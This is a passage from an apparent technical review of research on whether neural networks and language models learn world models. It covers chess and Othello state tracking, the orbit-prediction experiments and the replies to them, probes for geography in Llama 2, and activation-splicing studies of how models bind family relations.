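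The limit applies only to some kinds of state. The walker from the opening example is an easy case in theory. The heading depends only on how many right and left turns came before, not on their order, and once the heading at each step is known, the position can be found by counting the steps in each direction. Even four cups are manageable, because their shuffles can be broken down into a few rounds of counting, but shuffles of five cups can't be.

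Following a chess game is the same kind of problem as following the cups if the moves are written as start and end squares. "d3c4" doesn't name the piece, so working out what now stands on c4 may require following a long chain of earlier moves. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) builds on work by William Merrill and colleagues, who helped establish the limit on transformers and treated chess in this notation as an example of state tracking.

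The argument applies to sequences of unlimited length. For any fixed length, a large enough network can succeed, so the argument doesn't imply that a given network will fail at move 40. It also doesn't show that training will find a solution where one exists.

Models can get around the limit by writing reasoning tokens. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can use the result of one pass through its layers in a later pass. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle needs to apply only one shuffle at a time, which is easy. The number of steps it can follow then depends on how much it writes rather than on how many layers it has. However, a mistake in the written record carries over to every later step. If a model makes each update correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 40% chance of getting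 through 90 moves without an error.

### Language models playing without a board

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general language models track a chess game. In its "blindfold" mode, a model sees only the moves so far, as a conversation between the two players, and has to work out the position. The researchers asked two models that write long chains of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, to reconstruct the board in 100 such cases. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 5% of them and Doubao in 1%.

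Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this. When the researchers gave both models the position, each always named the piece on a given square correctly, and at least 99% of the moves they listed for it were legal. But they could not keep the record, and many answers even had the wrong number of moves. Doubao often got stuck repeating itself, so some of its failures may have more to do with producing a long text than with tracking the pieces.

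Liu and colleagues measured how often each model chose a legal move, but they didn't report reconstruction scores for models without long reasoning. The table compares legal-move rates on the same 1,000 positions when the models were given the board and when they were given only the moves. The models didn't receive a list of legal moves in either case.

| Model | Long written reasoning | Legal moves, board given | Legal moves, only moves given |
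|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | no | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | yes | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| o3 | yes | 98.0% | 86.9% |

Taking the board away made the reasoning models much worse but not the others. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao were trying to rebuild the board and getting it wrong, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen mostly looked up where their last move had ended and moved the same piece again. In one example, GPT-4.1's bishop had just gone to h3, and it answered with a move from h3 to e6. This is very close to the shortcut that Nanda had suggested a chatbot might use for chess. It often gives a legal move while requiring almost no knowledge of the position, so the result is not a good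 argument against reasoning. Claude was an exception, since it seemed to follow the game to some extent without writing the board out.

Game length supports this reading. For the four reasoning models, legal answers came after 70 to 88 turns of conversation on average, and illegal ones after 105 to 129. One would expect a model that keeps a written record to become more likely to make errors as the game goes on. For GPT-4.1, the average was 94 turns for both legal and illegal answers, which makes sense if it was hardly using the earlier moves.

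o3 shows that written reasoning can work much better than it did for DeepSeek-R1. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones are much better at long calculations, so the scores shouldn't be read as a current limit.

### Networks that keep a running state

Changing the network's design can also get around the depth limit. A *recurrent* network keeps a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory and updates it after every token, much as a person updates a mental picture of the board. Its memory after a thousand moves results from a thousand updates, even if the network has only one layer. Language model developers largely moved from recurrent designs to transformers, which are easier to train on many tokens at once, but some newer recurrent designs avoid much of this difficulty.

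Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three such designs: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. They trained each on 10 million human games from the website Lichess to output the full position after every move. Each position has 75 labels, which cover all 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights and two move counters. An answer counts only if all 75 are right. The benchmark tests whether a design can learn to track the position at all. Because the networks learned from the correct positions, success isn't evidence that a world model emerges from predicting moves.

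The researchers tested the networks on human games and on games of random legal moves. The random games come in two versions, one cut to the length of human games and one at full length. Human games in the test averaged 69 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and full-length random games averaged 328. Every move in the random games occurs in the training data, so only the positions and sequences are unfamiliar. The table gives the share of positions each network got completely right.

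| Design | Human games, 2 layers | Human games, 6 layers | Short random games, 2 layers | Short random games, 6 layers | Full random games, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4% | 99.96% | 39.1% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 96.6% | 99.95% | 74.7% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1% | 99.99% | 81.6% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1% | 99.96% | 88.4% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

With two layers, the recurrent designs do far better than the transformer, as the theory suggests. With six, the transformer nearly matches them on games of ordinary length and beats SLiCE on the short random games. Six layers are evidently enough for most games of about 70 moves. If only the larger networks were tested on human games, all four designs would seem to have mastered the task.

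The models did not track full-length games reliably. The six-layer transformer got 99.99% of positions right in the first 20 moves, 73% around move 250 and almost none after move 400. It tracked only 4.9% of these games from start to finish without an error, compared with 10.8% for Mamba-3, the best design.

The depth limit can't explain all of this, because the recurrent networks' scores also fell to zero by move 500. The networks had little practice with games that long, in which the move counters reach values that are rare in human play. Gated DeltaNet's low score is largely due to the counters. If only the 64 squares have to be right, it scores 87.4%, ahead of SLiCE at 85.0% and the transformer at 81.3%, though Mamba-3 still leads at 92.1%. Even after 500 moves, every design got at least 93% of the individual labels right, but one misplaced piece can make a later move look impossible.

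Accuracy also depends on how a recurrent model updates its memory. Walker and Lyons tested simpler versions of the recurrent designs, including a SLiCE in which each number in the memory changes independently of the others. This makes it hard to represent a swap, such as two cups trading places. With two layers, the simpler SLiCE got 52.5% of positions right in the short random games, compared with 74.7% for the full version. With six layers, it got 91.3%, compared with 96.6%. The simpler version has fewer weights than the full one with the same number of layers, but size alone doesn't explain the gap. The full version with four layers was smaller than the simpler one with six and got 94.4% right.

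## Whether learned states carry over to new tasks: the planetary orbit experiments

Walker and Lyons scored their chess networks on reporting the board, the task the networks had trained for. A network could do this well and still be unable to use the board for anything else. Kepler and Newton are the usual illustration of this difference. In the early 17th century, Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where Mars would be on a given night. Newton's law of gravitation gives the same orbits but also applies to cannonballs and tides. Keyon Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

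In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues ask whether networks trained to predict sequences have taken the same step, which would give them a world model in the strong sense. They conclude that the networks mostly have not, but other researchers have since disputed both the result and the test.

### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit many different rules, so a learner needs some tendency to prefer certain rules over others. This tendency is its *inductive bias*. If training on sequences has taught a network to work from the state, the network should prefer rules that depend on the state when it learns something new from little data. Vafa and colleagues test for this with an *inductive bias probe*. Despite the name, it reads nothing from the activations. It works as follows when the number of states is finite:

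1. The researcher invents a task by giving every state the answer 0 or 1 at random. Inputs that lead to the same state therefore have the same answer.
2. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 examples of the task, which means training it further and letting all its weights change.
3. The fine-tuned copy answers the same question for new inputs.
4. The researcher repeats this for 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.

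The examples don't settle the answers for states they leave out, so the scores compare the network's answers with one another and not with a correct answer. Let *m* be the fine-tuned network and φ(*x*), as before, the state for input *x*. The two measures, averaged over tasks and pairs of inputs, are:

- **Respecting state (R-IB):** the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′).
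- **Distinguishing state (D-IB):** 1 minus the probability that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′).

Because the answers are random, even an ideal learner gives two different states the same answer about half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Their simplest test case is a line of positions, which Vafa compares to a row of lily pads. A frog starts on pad 1 of five and calls out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move, and the network receives only the calls. Here are three short sequences:

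| Calls | Final pad | Number of "right" calls |
|---|---|---|
| right, left, right | 2 | 2 |
| stay, right | 2 | 1 |
| right, right | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the answer in one invented task is 1 for pads 2 and 5 and 0 for the others. A network that bases its answers on the frog's position should answer 1, 1 and 0 for the three sequences. Over many tasks, its answers to the first two sequences always agree, and its answers to the first and third agree about half the time.

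A network that only counts "right" calls must answer the first and third sequences alike in every task, so its D-IB on that pair is 0. Nothing in particular leads it to answer the first two alike, so its R-IB is lower too. Neither score means much without the other, as with compression and recall in the Connect-4 game.

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on such calls. With five pads, every network's top prediction was always a legal call, but the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored highest, with 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high with two or three pads and fell as the line lengthened. All the recurrent networks scored higher than the transformer, as one might expect for a task that amounts to keeping a tally.

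### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), into 7,000 bins, where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on these sequences, which totaled 20 billion tokens.

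The network was excellent at predicting planets' positions in new solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Guessing that a planet had not moved would have accounted for over 99.8% of the variation around its average position. The network's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

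The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. These are continuous, so the researchers used tasks whose answers were simple linear functions of the state, and compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

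Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on a task that Newton's law of gravitation solves. The force between a planet and its star is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of mass. The network only had to predict a force vector that pointed at the Sun, with a length inversely proportional to the square of the distance. It predicted the forces poorly, while an oracle that averaged the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

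Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the star's mass. Another was sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). The same search on the oracle's predictions produced Newton's law for all five samples.

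Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas may not support that conclusion, since all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. If the network's answers followed no short formula, the search would probably return a different formula for each sample. In either case, the answers did not follow Newton's law.

The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path in these simulations, so nobody could work out the force from the path alone. To compensate, the fine-tuning data included two labelled points from every test system. The network had to retain what those points implied about each of many systems, whereas the oracle was given the masses. A further check avoids this problem by using two bodies of similar mass, which both move noticeably, so their paths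 reveal both masses. A network trained on 10 million such pairs led to the formula *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which at least shrinks with distance but is still wrong.

### Language models on the same problem

Language models also made mostly poor predictions, even though Newton's law appears many times in the text they train on. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, five simulated solar systems each. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave an "outcome" for ten of them without explaining what it was, and asked for the other outcomes. The outcomes were the sizes of the gravitational force. The formulas fitted to the models' predictions were simpler than the orbit network's, but they did not match Newton's law either.

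The models could have checked for an inverse-square law by multiplying each known outcome by the squared distance. For the two outcomes visible in the published example, this gives about 0.0212 both times, so the models missed a pattern that was in the data. However, they also had to write out hundreds of small numbers, and the test doesn't separate failing to recognize the law from failing to apply it.

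Two other attempts suggest that the set-up matters a good deal, though each is only a single case. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro simulated observations of the sky disguised as measurements from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes it had tried circles around a central body but not ellipses, though Panchekha concedes that hiding the spherical nature of the measurements may have made the task too hard. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, a language model proposed a force proportional to 1/*r* instead of the textbook 1/*r*², and wrote it as working code.

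### Enough of the board

Othello is a puzzling case for the inductive bias probe, because editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board changes its moves as it should. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello games, then gave them invented tasks that assigned each board a random answer. All the test inputs came from openings that play the same moves in different orders, so a network could not succeed just by checking which squares had been played. The table compares networks pretrained on games with networks fine-tuned from random weights.

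| Network | R-IB, random weights | R-IB, trained on games | D-IB, random weights | D-IB, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on 20 million games did not change the transformer's R-IB, which measures how well a model treats identical boards alike, but lowered its D-IB, which measures how well a model tells different boards apart. The other networks' R-IB rose and their D-IB fell.

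Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks keep only as much of the board as they need for their original task, listing the legal moves. They fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the true one exactly.

Among pairs of different boards, the transformer's D-IB was 0.458 when the two boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they had different ones. Every other network also had a lower D-IB for pairs with the same legal moves. This fits the gap in the argument from prediction, since a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing boards that allow the same ones.

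However, this explains only a small part of why the overall score is well below 1. The transformer's D-IB for all pairs was 0.624, almost the same as its score for pairs of boards with different legal moves, so pairs with the same legal moves must be rare.

One possible explanation is the design of the test. The invented tasks give every board an independent random answer, even if two boards differ by a single disc. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give similar boards similar answers, which would worsen its D-IB score, even though similar boards do have similar answers to most useful questions.

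Training on games helped a great deal on such questions. When Vafa and colleagues tested the networks on whether there were more black or white discs, the transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% with random starting weights to 95.6% after training on games. On whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, it rose from 85.5% to 96.5%. The transformer evidently carried over much of what it had learned about the board. The results on the invented tasks are therefore better evidence that it doesn't treat the board as a single indivisible state than that it lacks a reusable representation of the board.

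### The reply: position, noise and memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how its designers set up the task. They start with the 7,000 bins, each of which is about 0.014 AU (roughly 2 million kilometres) wide and has its own token. Before training, the network's lists of numbers for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for any other two, so it has to learn from data which bins are next to each other.

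Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, and it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. When they plotted the recovered positions for a circular orbit, the points formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. They argue that without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

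To find out what makes the map better or worse, they trained small networks on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line in a sine wave. With *D* training tokens and *V* bins, the part of the variation that the probe missed followed

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 · *D*^−1.15 · *V*^1.33.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Ten times as many bins therefore require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each token made little difference.

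The formula doesn't explain the original result, though. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a shortfall of about one ten-millionth, but the measured shortfall was 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that the gains from more data slow markedly at large scale. The network also predicted positions so accurately that it must have had some usable information about where the bins were. Later layers may well have computed what the token lists lacked, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

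Liu and colleagues' remedy was to replace the bins with coordinates given as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had found worked less well. Liu and colleagues attributed the weaker results to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates outperformed the best choice of bins at every amount of data they tested. Without noise, bins could still do better when data was plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred them.

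Which quantities linear probes recovered best depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, the probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. With only two, they recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian, and the Keplerian network made better predictions.

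The mathematics shows why two positions push a network towards forces. Write **r**ₜ for the planet's position at step *t* and Δ for the time between steps. To a good approximation,

**r**ₜ₊₁ = 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ − Δ² *GM* **r**ₜ/|**r**ₜ|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the pull of a star with mass *M*, the only part left to learn. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow that curve without needing the force.

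The equation also shows that this problem is much easier than the original. Liu and colleagues used a single planet and a fixed star that always had the same mass. If the star's mass varied, as it did for Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not be enough to predict the third, because the strength of the pull would be unknown. Liu and colleagues also did not fine-tune their networks on a new task. They showed that the force can be read from the networks, which is evidence for a world model in the weak sense, but the study they were replying to was about the strong sense.

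### What fine-tuning measures

A more direct challenge to the inductive bias probe is that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge the probe is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) and compared several ways of extracting the force from the network. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimate and the true force on 50 sets of unfamiliar systems.

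| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network's activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The gap between the first two rows means that the network had computed something close to the force, which is hard to read from the coordinates alone. A formula fitted to the probe's output contained 1/*r*² plus a leftover term, so it was only roughly Newton's law. After full fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the activations, while mass was as easy to read as before. Internò and colleagues blame this partly on the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

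That explanation works for the force arrows in our own solar system, which has only one Sun, but not for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained them after fine-tuning on 9,000 systems whose stars varied tenfold in mass. The comparison between the probe and the fine-tuned model is also fair only if both were trained on equally varied examples.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have already learned a quantity when it hadn't. Internò and colleagues tested networks on simulated supernovae, which none of them predicted well. Probes found almost no trace of the explosion's internal energy in the activations, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation from about 0.2 to 0.71, apparently because the network learned the quantity during the test. Vafa and colleagues guard against this in Othello and on the line of lily pads by also fine-tuning networks with random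 weights, but the scores they report still depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 10 examples per task, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB. With 500, it scored 0.58 on R-IB and 0.85 on D-IB.

Even so, a network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, including a planet under inverse-square gravity. A linear probe could read the planet's energy with an R² of 0.80. They then replaced the encoded energy with the value from a different state and measured whether the prediction shifted to match. The correlation was −0.02, so the edit had no systematic effect.

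This is a good reason to intervene on the orbit networks, but they may still use their force representations. A network can predict a planet's next position without using the planet's energy, whereas the force (or something equivalent) determines how the path bends. Liao and Cao also changed only one direction in the activations, which they note can understate an effect.

Fine-tuning therefore measures what a network can use when it is trained further in a particular way, not what it had already learned. The result may depend on the data, the number of examples and how many weights are trained. This is still useful to know because many people adapt pretrained networks this way. The orbit network seems to have contained a rough representation of the force that ordinary fine-tuning failed to use. Training only a small readout on the same few labels, with the rest of the network frozen, would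 help show whether the network lacked the knowledge or fine-tuning damaged it.

### What the designer has to supply

Liu and colleagues present their changes as minimal assumptions: nearby places are similar, predictions should survive small errors, and the future depends on the recent past. None of these involves gravity. But limiting the network to two positions is a strong hint that position and velocity are all it needs. They chose two because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. Someone studying an unknown system would have to guess the number, and choosing by prediction accuracy would have led them towards the longer window and the ellipses.

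Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, supplied physics more explicitly. They kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction, but also trained the network to output the planet's angular momentum, a quantity that combines its mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. The average squared error of long forecasts fell from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². The 1.08 figure is uncertain because it varied enormously between three training runs, but the error fell in all three.

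In a separate test, Christou and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the direction of each predicted force on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is at right angles to the true force. The plain network averaged 0.34. A network that used positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its own representation of the planet would change, averaged 0.54. So the right assumptions can help a network reuse what it has learned, even with bins. But this result comes from one training run per design, and the predicted forces are still far from Newton's law.

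These experiments leave open whether prediction alone can lead to physical law, because their data gave little advantage to learning Newton's laws over Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and computed each path from Kepler's equation. Liu and colleagues used one planet at a time, and Christou and colleagues built their multi-planet systems from independent orbits. In such data, each planet stays on a fixed ellipse, so a network that fits ellipses makes no errors that a law of force would correct. With several bodies of similar mass, the orbits would no longer be ellipses, and a network would have to account for the forces in some form to predict accurately.

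## Maps and spatial relations in models trained on ordinary text

Researchers can't compute the true state behind ordinary text the way they can for a board game or a simulated orbit. To look for world models in language models, they have therefore mostly started with facts they can look up, such as where a city is or when a person died.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, a family of text-only models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of date. The table gives the R² of the probes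 on names not used to train them.

| Names | What the probe predicted | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
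| *New York Times* headlines | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Llama 2 is an old model, so these scores show what training on text had achieved by 2023, not the most it can achieve. More complex probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the map could come from the probe. If the activations only marked which country a place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies from its training examples and then put every French town in the middle of France. They therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training. They scored each prediction by the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the true spot than its own, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the probe had never seen the country. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction but at the wrong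 spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that Llama 2 has coordinates of its own, which a probe has to learn to convert into latitude and longitude.

### How much word association explains

A probe might also find a map simply because people use similar words about neighbouring places. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's data with *static word vectors*. These are lists of numbers that summarize which words a word tends to appear near, and they are the same in every sentence. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the result.

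The averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates, so more than half of Llama 2's score can be achieved without a language model. The names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places were closer to the names of American universities such as Purdue. Together, such words provide a good deal of information about where a place is, even though none of them states a coordinate.

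Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two towns with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors that each belong to a single Wikipedia article. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector.

| Representation | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
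| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The article vectors have an unfair advantage because the researcher tells the probe which place is meant, and the list of places also comes from Wikipedia. Llama 2's typical error is still less than a third of the article vectors' error.

Most of Llama 2's lead comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 or more, so a model can reach 0.9 without any information about where places are within their countries. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing continent's places.

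Llama 2's activations do seem to contain more information about a place's location than its country, though. Ordering places correctly within each country does little to reduce the error of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a country label could predict and trained a new probe, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the United States also scored at least 0.80, although they could have relied on states in the way that a world probe can rely on countries.

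So high probe scores are poor evidence that Llama 2 arranges places as a map does, but the objection doesn't show that the model has no map. If a model can learn geography from text, it must learn it from the words people use about places.

Gurnee and Tegmark worked with dates in their best-described test of whether the model uses the information the probes read. They found a single unit in the 7-billion-weight model whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a famous work and ended with "was written in 19", then fixed the unit at different values. This could change the decade the model predicted for each of the three works they show. The result is some evidence for a world model in the middle sense, but it concerns decades rather than places. Gurnee and Tegmark say they conjecture, and have not shown, that the model uses these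 representations in a fuller model of the world.

A linear probe may also be the wrong tool for describing how the model's representations are laid out. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data to fit curved surfaces to Llama 2's activations, and reports finding them for both place and time.

### Splicing two family trees

A model can learn where Paris is from thousands of documents, but it has to work out the relations between people in a new story from the story itself. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied how 11 open models do this. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families and had about 0.6 to 70 billion weights.

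Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a relation that followed from them. The 14 settings were of four kinds: family trees, orderings such as who is older, networks in which one thing promotes or suppresses another, and groups of equivalent items. The prompts included no worked examples, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

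In most settings, models with more than about ten billion weights reliably inferred relations that the prompt had not stated. They still did so when the researchers replaced the names with random three-letter strings. Word association can't explain this, because one random string is no more likely than another to appear near words about mothers or daughters.

Qin and colleagues considered two ways in which a model might store "Alice has daughter Beth":

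- **Tagging:** the activations at "Beth" include a label that means "has mother Alice".
- **Binding:** the activations represent a family structure without names, and attach each name to a role in it.

Both would give the same answers to ordinary questions. To separate them, the researchers spliced together activations from two prompts, which they call a *mosaic* experiment:

1. The model reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and the researchers save its activations for every token at every layer.
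2. The model reads "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona", and they save those activations too.
3. They take the first set and replace the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve".
4. They hold the spliced activations fixed and ask the model a question, such as who Eve's mother is.

If models use tags, the activations at "Eve" include the label "has mother Daisy", so the answer should be Daisy. If models use binding, the answer should be Alice, because "Eve" had the same role in her family as "Beth" had in the other one, and the splice changes only the name attached to that role. The models treated Alice as Eve's mother, as binding predicts.

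The models also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, which the researchers had not expected. As text, the spliced prompt would read "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which gives Eve no daughter. A model that stored the two sentences separately could not have given these answers. The models must have represented the middle family member as a single role shared by both sentences, so Eve replaced Beth in both. Qin and colleagues found this pattern in all 14 settings and in every model that could do the task.

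The names and roles combine in a simple way. If **a**(*n*, *s*) stands for the activations at name *n* in role *s*, then approximately

**a**(*n*, *s*) = **name**(*n*) + **role**(*s*).

Moving a person from one role to another should therefore change the activations by the same amount whoever the person is. The researchers estimated this change by placing the same name in two roles and subtracting one set of activations from the other. In a new prompt with other names, they added the difference to one person's activations and subtracted it from another's. In most settings and models, the answers changed as if the two people had traded roles. This also explains why random names cause so little trouble, because a role learned from many real families works with any name.

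### Links or coordinates

The walker from the opening example could track their position by updating it after every step. Similarly, a model reading about a family could record that Carol is two generations below Alice by the time it reaches "Carol". Or it could store only the links from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol, and combine them when a question requires it.

Qin and colleagues tested this with another splice. This time the second prompt was "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They took the activations for its second sentence and put them into the original prompt, which contains the same sentence. If the model stores only links, Carol should remain Alice's granddaughter. If the model keeps a running position, the new activations at "Carol" carry the position of a sister.

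The models generally treated Carol as a granddaughter, so they relied mainly on links. In some cases, mostly family trees, the answers shifted towards "sister", sometimes almost completely. Qin and colleagues also found traces of the earlier relation in the activations for the later one, so some models do part of the combining as they read. They don't know why this affects some questions and not others.

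Another experiment shows that the links can be inconsistent with each other. A transformer stores pairs of *keys* and *values* for each token. The key determines which later tokens retrieve the pair, and the value is what they retrieve. The researchers found that models use one set of pairs to look up a person's role from the name, and another to look up the name from the role. They changed only the second set for Alice, using values from Daisy's prompt. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother, so its two answers did not fit a single family tree.

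These experiments are strong evidence that language models build a representation of a newly described situation and use it to answer questions. But the situations are very small, with three members and two relations, and they are purely relational. None of the questions depends on how much older Alice is than Beth, or how far apart they live. The "cognitive map" that Qin and colleagues describe is closer to a diagram of who is connected to whom than to a map drawn to scale.

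### Position and heading

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of positions and directions in two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They wrote three kinds of problem with 2 to 10 steps and had the models choose an answer without writing out any reasoning. The table gives English-language results for the versions trained to follow instructions.

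| Problem | Qwen, correct answers | Qwen, best probe R² | Llama, best probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where one object is from another, given a chain of relations like "A is left of B" | 49% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Which way someone faces after several turns | 28% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Final coordinates after moves, rotations, reflections and scaling | 62% | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The paper also gives a second, inconsistent figure of about 0.25 for Qwen's score on the last problem. With either figure, the probes recover positions only roughly, and much less accurately than probes recover the board from Othello-GPT.

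Llama got no more than 4% of the answers right, which is worse than guessing, so it probably had trouble with the answer format. But the probes worked as well on Llama as on Qwen. Evidently a model can compute something about position and still fail to turn it into an answer.

The heading result is the most surprising, because heading should be one of the easier things for a transformer to track. The probe might have missed a running count of turns, but Qwen probably had no usable record of the heading. Its answers were close to guessing, and its wrong answers favoured common directions such as north and east.

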